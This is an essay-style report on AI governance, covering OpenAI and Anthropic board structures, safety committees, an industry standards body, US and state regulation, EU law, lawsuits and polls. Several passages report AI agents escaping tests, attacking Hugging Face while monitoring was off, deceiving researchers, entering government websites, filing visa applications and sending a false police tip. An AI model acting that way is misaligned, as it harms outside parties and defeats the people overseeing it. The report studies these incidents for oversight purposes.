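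### Why cause is hard to establish, and what would settle it

AI spread through offices just as interest rates rose, companies ended their pandemic hiring spree and many staff began to work from home. Any of these could make it harder for new graduates to find work. Companies also choose whether to adopt AI, which distorts comparisons between those that do and those that don't. SIEPR cites a study in which employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 per cent over the next two years. AI may have helped them grow, but growing firms also have more money to spend on software.

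Better evidence would show who receives the money each firm saves by using AI. Suppose an accountancy firm charges $100 for a tax return and spends $60 of it on wages. It buys AI for $5 a return, and wages fall to $30, which leaves $25 for someone to gain. Customers get it if competition forces the price down to $75, and the remaining employees get it if the firm raises their pay. Otherwise, the owners keep it. If the AI developer later raises its price from $5 to $30 because the firm can no longer manage without its product, the whole gain passes to the developer and its suppliers. Economists could measure the split if they had records of prices, pay, profits and software bills from many firms that adopted AI at different times.

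The strongest sign that AI is shifting income from workers to owners across the economy would be a labour share that fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, starting after they adopted it, while their prices held steady. If it fell just as fast in industries that hardly use AI, something else would probably be responsible. Statisticians would also need to subtract the cost of replacing equipment from owners' income, because AI chips go out of date quickly and part of that income only pays for new ones. Amodei wants governments to collect much more detailed data on job losses, since they have access to records that no company does. Tax records could also show who owns shares in the companies profiting from AI, and so whether those profits reach a few thousand people or many millions.

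## Whether AI companies can restrain themselves

When owners can gain as much as Anthropic's have, any developer has a strong reason to release its next model quickly. The founders of Anthropic and OpenAI expected this kind of pressure. Each company has an unusual legal structure that gives some power to people who are supposed to put its mission ahead of its profits.

### How OpenAI's board lost to its staff and investors

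OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It later added a business, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed Altman left the board.

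OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive. But they could not make engineers stay or investors keep paying for compute, and without staff and funding they would have controlled very little. Many employees also held a financial stake in the company that might have become worthless if it had collapsed.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. An independent review found that the board acted because trust had broken down, not because it was worried about the technology. The directors gave the public almost no reasons. A board that halted one dangerous model and published the test results might keep the support of far more of its staff than one that removed a popular chief executive with little explanation.

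### The foundation's powers since 2025

OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and two state attorneys general objected. Delaware's attorney general had standing because, under state law, the office represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In October 2025, after a year of review, OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, stayed in charge.

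The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. Only the foundation's own board can decide to give up these shares.

Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. If a model would earn $10 billion but tests showed it could help attackers shut down power stations, the directors could not count the $10 billion in favour of releasing it. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's safety decisions. It can demand changes and halt a release, even when a model has passed the company's own risk tests. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert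 Bartlett called it unusual for a nonprofit with a minority stake to hold such powers.

Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a substitute then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee does not normally make this decision and has to step in if it disagrees.

Two features of the foundation make that less likely. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), so most of them are reviewing their own work when they supervise the company. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second separate director. The foundation also holds a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion. A halt that cut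 OpenAI's value by 10 per cent would cost the foundation about $20 billion that it could have given to charity, a loss that even a director with no shares could find hard to ignore.

California's attorney general can take disputes about the agreement to court, and neither side can end it alone. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, alters its mission, weakens the foundation's rights or moves its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI has no similar duty to give notice of a dangerous model, but its senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

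### When the safety committee has acted

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, a group that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, calls this encouraging in its *Update* (2026) but points out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. A two-month delay that lost OpenAI customers would be much stronger evidence of independence than a two-day delay to finish a test.

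The committee's role in the summer's break-ins is unknown. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's own tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents then attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The software that normally monitors models' reasoning had not been running during these tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

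The incident also exposed a gap in the committee's powers. The models that broke out were still in training and testing, while the strongest measure the agreement names is halting a release. The committee oversees development too, but the agreement does not mention a power to stop a training run or an internal test. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. A part-time committee can review a finished model before launch, but it is poorly placed to notice a test going wrong over a holiday weekend.

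### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. A week later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

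The model's strength and its fault seem to have been closely related. Jain said it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it cannot open a file will finish more jobs, but it may also bypass an access restriction that someone set on purpose.

This was real restraint, because OpenAI gave up a product it had expected to be a major improvement and told the public that its own tests had gone badly. But it gave up less than it might have, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, and so still had new products to sell. The announcement also came two months after the company had disclosed the Hugging Face attack and one day before AI executives met President Trump. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*, roughly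 a month after the original launch window.

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and its managers acted on them. That speaks well of both, but the company agreed that the model was unsafe. The case does not show what would happen if the managers wanted to go ahead and somebody else wanted them to stop.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and can remove four of its seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors. Since the share sale of November 2026, the founders have held 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so in practice they choose those three.

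The founders' majority protects Anthropic from investors who might want faster releases. The public sale covered about 5 per cent of the company, and a hedge fund that bought all of those shares could not elect anyone. The majority also protects the founders from everyone else, and because Amodei is both a founder and the chief executive, he helps choose three of the people who supervise him.

The trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three and dismiss Amodei, but only if all four voted together. Much therefore depends on who the trustees are and which directors they pick. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have kept the trust faithful to the company's mission or made it less independent.

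Frazier has also not seen any explicit rule that the board decides whether Anthropic releases a dangerous model. Unlike OpenAI's committee, the trust cannot halt a release directly. It would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to order the chief executive to halt the release or appoint a new chief executive. This would take time, and a board that tried it might face a revolt like the one OpenAI's board faced.

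Outsiders have little legal power to enforce either company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit, and in a company as large as Anthropic they need to own at least $2 million of its stock. Someone harmed by an Anthropic model could sue for that harm, but not for the company's neglect of a mission that is supposed to serve everyone.

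### Promises that a company can rewrite

Both developers also publish safety policies, which say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Amodei's call in September for the whole industry to slow down fits this reasoning.

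The argument may well be right about the effects of a pause. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, it was much closer to having to give something up to keep that promise. Whether or not the decision was right, Anthropic could make it without anyone else's consent, whereas OpenAI cannot withdraw from its agreement with California unless the attorney general agrees.

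OpenAI has also narrowed its commitments. Its main policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires it to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of ability in areas such as hacking until it has suitable safeguards. In May 2026 it published a second, weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain says omits that requirement. OpenAI wrote the second document to comply with California's SB 53, which penalises developers for breaking the frameworks they publish under the law. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically asks developers to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it.

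The older document also had a gap, since it did not describe the safeguards for a model at the critical level. OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability to be critical before it had added these safeguards. OpenAI had to devise protections as it went along, such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access.

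The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development and recommends that Anthropic reverse a change in version 3.0, but it credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and industry-leading transparency.

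### Warnings from critics and staff

On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories complain that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite its dropped commitment to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI developed faster. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, and within a week more than a thousand people had done so.

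Because the signatories are so varied, the statement is harder to dismiss as the work of one faction, but also harder to interpret. A safety researcher may sign because Anthropic is moving too fast, and an enthusiast because its warnings seem hypocritical. The statement is also compatible with the institute's praise, since a developer can be more careful than its competitors and still be unsafe.

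Six days later Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

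Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe. The summer's break-ins support that view, since they involved models that no customer had used. An internal-only model would also not be subject to the controls that apply at release, including the clearest power of OpenAI's committee.

Employees may be the strongest check either company has. In 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed the board's removal of the chief executive within four days, which no regulator has come close to doing. But their own wealth depended on the company at the time, and it is unclear whether they would use the same power to stop a launch that would make them richer.

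### Who holds which power

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the directors | The foundation appoints all of them | The trust appoints four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| Who can stop a release | Altman or a substitute; the foundation's safety committee | Management; the board could intervene, but no explicit public rule requires its approval |
| Who outside can see the evidence | Four evaluation groups, in a pilot since November 2026; California's attorney general, through regular meetings | Outside evaluators, under a pledge of September 2026; investors, through required disclosures |
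| Who can impose consequences | The foundation, by removing directors; California's attorney general, in court; the state, with fines under SB 53 | The trust, by removing its four directors; shareholders, in court; the state, with fines under SB 53 |

Only some of these powers are known to have been used. OpenAI's old board dismissed the chief executive, but he was reinstated. The safety committee has twice formally asked for a delay, and OpenAI's management has shelved a model. The attorneys general forced OpenAI to change its restructuring plan, the clearest case of a public body overruling a frontier developer on how it is governed. Anthropic's trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but it is not known to have removed one or blocked a management decision.

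Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop something "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. By that standard, there is a little evidence of the OpenAI committee's power and none yet of the power of Anthropic's trust. The standard may be unfair to the trust, because managers who know it can replace the board's majority may avoid decisions that would provoke it. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this kind of influence from a trust that was simply passive, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want tests.

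### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Outside testers have often had only a short time with a nearly finished model. Someone with an employee's access can watch a model during training, read internal reports and question the engineers. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have asked about the agents' unauthorised traffic when engineers first noticed it in May, which an evaluator who received the finished model in August could not have done.

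OpenAI began a pilot on 16 November in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure on-site workspace and procedures for handling disputes, managing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

This arrangement lets outsiders learn substantially more. In Rost's terms, it supplies information and some debate, but no judgment. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell OpenAI and, subject to the agreed procedures, the public, but OpenAI could still release the model. The arrangement also depends on the company's continuing goodwill, and an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

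Public criticism from an evaluator could still put pressure on developers. A bank about to buy a model might reconsider if METR had warned against it, and a victim's lawyer could use the warning to show that the developer knew of the danger.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The companies' most ambitious joint plan is to create their own standards body. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies have not said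 how it would enforce any of this.

Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American securities brokers regulate themselves. Funded by its members, FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, investigates complaints, and can fine or expel firms that misbehave. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and keeps authority over consequential decisions.

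Suppose a broker puts a retired client's savings into risky shares because they pay a high commission. FINRA can investigate the broker and expel the firm. Expulsion is severe because the law requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. The broker can appeal to the SEC, so the industry cannot use its rules to drive out an honest competitor. If FINRA's members tried to weaken the rule against such sales, the SEC could refuse to approve the change.

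Suppose that SAFA's standards required a test for hacking ability, and a member failed it but released the model anyway. SAFA could expel the company, which would lose its certificate but keep its model, data centres and customers. Losing the certificate might matter if insurers, hospitals or government departments insisted on one, but no law requires a developer to belong. The members could also agree to make the test easier without any public body's approval. Austin argues that FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent. Industry funding is a smaller problem than it may seem, since brokers pay for FINRA too.

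The original idea included a supervisor. Thomas (2026) proposed a federally supervised version in April, and Google adopted that structure in its policy framework in June. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a body that the leading developers would fund, with independent experts and representatives of open-source AI on its board. According to Fortune (2026), the version under discussion that month would have come under the SEC. The plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026) adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. SAFA therefore lacks a supervisor partly because of the government, and is not simply a scheme to avoid regulation.

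There are good reasons to let the industry do much of the technical work. Developers know best how to test their models, and a specialist body can revise a test in weeks when a legislature might take years. The Cato Institute similarly argues that self-regulation is more adaptive. These are reasons to have experts write the tests, but they don't justify giving the companies being tested the final word on the results.

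SAFA's reach and independence are also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments, although it could include them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that its standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors. The candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Christiano. METR is one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, and Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Few people know enough to supervise frontier AI, so some are bound to hold several roles, but each extra role makes it harder for them to be independent in the others.

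A public supervisor might even help the companies. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids companies to restrict competition among themselves. Austin notes that developers have called this the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. In the White House accord, the administration appears to let them meet and set standards, but it could withdraw that permission or prosecute them if it disliked the result. If SAFA asked its members to delay their next models by three months, they would need assurance that the delay was lawful, which only a government can give.

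## Whether elected governments oversee AI developers

In the United States, a company does not need government approval to train or release a frontier model. The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord, public warnings and a consumer protection inquiry. Three states have passed laws that require the largest developers to disclose how they manage risk. European officials have stronger powers, including the power to take a model off the market.

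### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the accord calls on developers of frontier models to set up. First, staff monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. Second, another internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all three and makes sure that the company acts.

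These layers address a weakness. A second team might have noticed, for example, that OpenAI's monitoring software was off before the Hugging Face break-in. But the reports go no further than the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to a government agency. The board may also depend on the person it supervises, as at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace the directors.

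The accord creates no new legal requirements, so a company could break its promise by dismissing its outside auditor without breaking the law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks thought the job was done. The promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can treat a company's false public claims about its safety practices as deception.

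### A reporting rule without a stated penalty

Ten days after the signing, the administration took a firmer position. Anthropic had told officials that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of the applications, and nobody hacked its systems. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model.

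Trump had recently created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders include the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. The task force responded that companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that did not report an incident.

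A duty to report also works only if the company notices the problem. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, weeks after most of the applications, so the State Department would have been unaware of them for much of that time even if Anthropic had complied perfectly.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force will commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and a Pentagon official will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and hacks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

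### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. The demands cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency also plans to make senior executives testify. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a court to enforce the demand.

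Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and that it covers METR, the independent evaluator. There is a case for examining an evaluator that works closely with the companies it assesses. But an evaluator that expects a subpoena may become more careful about what it writes, and the public would then learn less.

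The FTC's powers fit some AI risks much better than others. If a developer advertised that it monitored every test and its emails showed that it did not, the agency would have a straightforward deception case. If the developer had promised nothing, the FTC would have to prove that its conduct was legally unfair, meaning that it caused substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that the benefits of the conduct did not outweigh it. The agency has no power to test a model before release or to license its training, and it can usually fine a company only after the company has broken an earlier order.

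### Power through threats

Trump has threatened developers that slow AI down, and in September he said he would not allow the "destruction" of the industry (Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*). That month he also dismissed calls for new rules, saying all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

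In an interview published on 8 November, Trump said that someone had reported the leader of a major AI company for "doing something bad with AI", and that a warning about jail had changed the leader's behaviour. He did not name the leader or the company, and EconoTimes' *Trump Says Jail Warning Changed Unnamed AI Company Leader's Behavior* notes that nobody has verified the story.

Even if the warning prevented something terrible, it shows why critics see discretion without accountability. If the executive had broken the law, a prosecutor could have brought charges and a court could have heard both sides. If not, the government threatened someone with jail for something legal. Either way, the story doesn't give other companies enough information to know what they must not do, or voters enough to judge whether the president used the power well. This comes close to what Pettit would call domination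 by the government.

The policy can also change without a change in the law. In mid-September the president was considered a sufficient safeguard, but by 9 October incident reporting was compulsory. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that in mid-November Trump was again warning against rules that would "stifle" the industry.

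### The administration's reasons

Trump's main reason is competition with China. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead. A slowdown that bound only American companies might hand the lead to developers over whom American voters have even less control. This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause, but a weak one against incident reports or audits, which take little of a developer's time and money.

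The administration also suspects the companies' motives. Ferguson has said they are trying to frighten Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" to keep out smaller competitors (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). He doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemption from antitrust law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow down together, a request the administration calls "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

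The request for an exemption reveals little about the companies' motives, because they would need one for a sincere joint slowdown and a cartel would also ask for one. Ferguson's suspicion is a good reason for the government to set the terms of any slowdown, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since rules can exempt small companies, as the state laws do.

Trump also has an electoral mandate, which no company's chief executive can claim. He won the 2024 election on a Republican platform that promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. A decision not to regulate can be as democratic as a decision to regulate. But courts and Congress are still supposed to check how an elected president uses the powers of the office.

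### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government, with laws that put the heaviest duties on large frontier developers. California and New York define these as frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Large developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who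 report concerns.

The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. An AI system's escape from control counts if it causes death or injury. An incident without such harm can still count if, for example, the model deceived its developer to get around safeguards, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require it to report the incident.

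New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a fifth of the time California normally allows (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits matter because an auditor can check whether a company has kept the promises in its published framework.

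The fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of revenue, like a $100 fine for someone who earns $50,000. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Several violations would cost more, and an official finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could alarm customers and help people who sue. But if a month's delay would cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, the company will not wait just to avoid the fine.

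Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Their AI laws mainly require developers to give the public information and penalize those that withhold it.

### Attempts to override the states

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law that would replace many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework for AI, which was still a proposal in July 2026. In September, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

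Supporters of a single national standard argue that companies should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. That would be a heavy burden if the rules conflicted, but so far they mostly differ in strictness, so a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. A better argument is that it is undemocratic for California's legislature to decide how a company treats users in Texas. Federal law could settle that, but if Congress cancelled the state rules without passing its own, people in every state would lose the protection those rules provide.

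### What European law already requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

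The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $68 billion, the maximum is about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

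These powers fit the definition of democratic oversight better than anything in American law. European voters don't elect the commissioners directly, but they elect the European Parliament, which approves the Commission and can dismiss it. The powers are new, and they mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe. If OpenAI or Anthropic kept its strongest model for internal use in California, European officials might have little power over it.

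An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, but not its duties on general-purpose models. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as software that sorts job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

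### Money in elections

AI companies and their investors also spend money to influence who gets elected to write the rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It supports candidates who want a single, light national framework instead of state laws. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards (*Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*, 2026).

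On these figures, the groups that want lighter rules had more than nine times what Anthropic gave. Even Anthropic's gift was twenty times California's maximum fine for one violation. Voters are better off when both sides are funded than when only one is, but a legislator who owes a seat to Anthropic's money may still regulate Anthropic too gently, or write rules that favor it over its competitors.

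### Oversight through the courts

Public officials can use general laws when they lack a specific AI law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and in September asked a court for a temporary injunction, alleging inadequate safety measures. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about how safe ChatGPT is.

California followed on 16 November with a suit over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit therefore concerns how OpenAI tests models before release, which most product law does not cover.

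On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other nonprofits sued all five American frontier developers in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

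The nonprofits have a harder task than the state because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice, while the attorney general need not show a loss. California's highest court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time it had to divert to fighting an unfair practice, which may help the nonprofits. But to rule for them, the judge would still have to find that building a frontier model is unfair in itself, which legislators have debated for years without resolving.

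A lawsuit can supply all three parts of accountability that Rost describes. The company must hand over documents, its managers must answer questions under oath, and a judge can impose consequences. California's attorney general also answers to voters. But a case can take years, and developers release new models every few months, so a court may rule on safeguards that are no longer in use. A temporary injunction is quicker, but a judge will rarely grant one without strong evidence of imminent harm.

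### What the polls show

Most Americans say they want rules for AI. For *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

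The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The institute's wording invites agreement, since few people would ask for a dangerous product before it was shown to be safe. Gallup's question is fairer because it includes a drawback, but it doesn't mention China, and support might well be lower if people had to weigh the risk of a Chinese lead.

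Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have increased support for rules. The margins are far larger than the sampling error, which is about two percentage points in surveys of this size, and they make it hard to argue that regulation would be forced on an unwilling public. The surveys do not show which rules people want. Someone who chose "rules" might be content with California's disclosure law, an industry standards body or compulsory testing before release.

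Polls also do not measure how much people care. Suppose that 80 of every 100 voters favour rules and 9 oppose them, but only 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over AI, compared with 15 per cent of the opponents. A candidate who backs regulation would then gain 1.6 votes and lose 1.35. For a net gain of 0.25 votes per 100, a politician could reasonably worry more about an opponent with $125 million to spend.

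## Proposals for public power over AI development

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow. The polls leave open who should slow it and how.

Dario Amodei has proposed that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block a dangerous release. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want a global citizens' assembly to help set the pace of AI. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot to represent a population study a question and then decide it or give advice on it.

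### Testing models like aircraft

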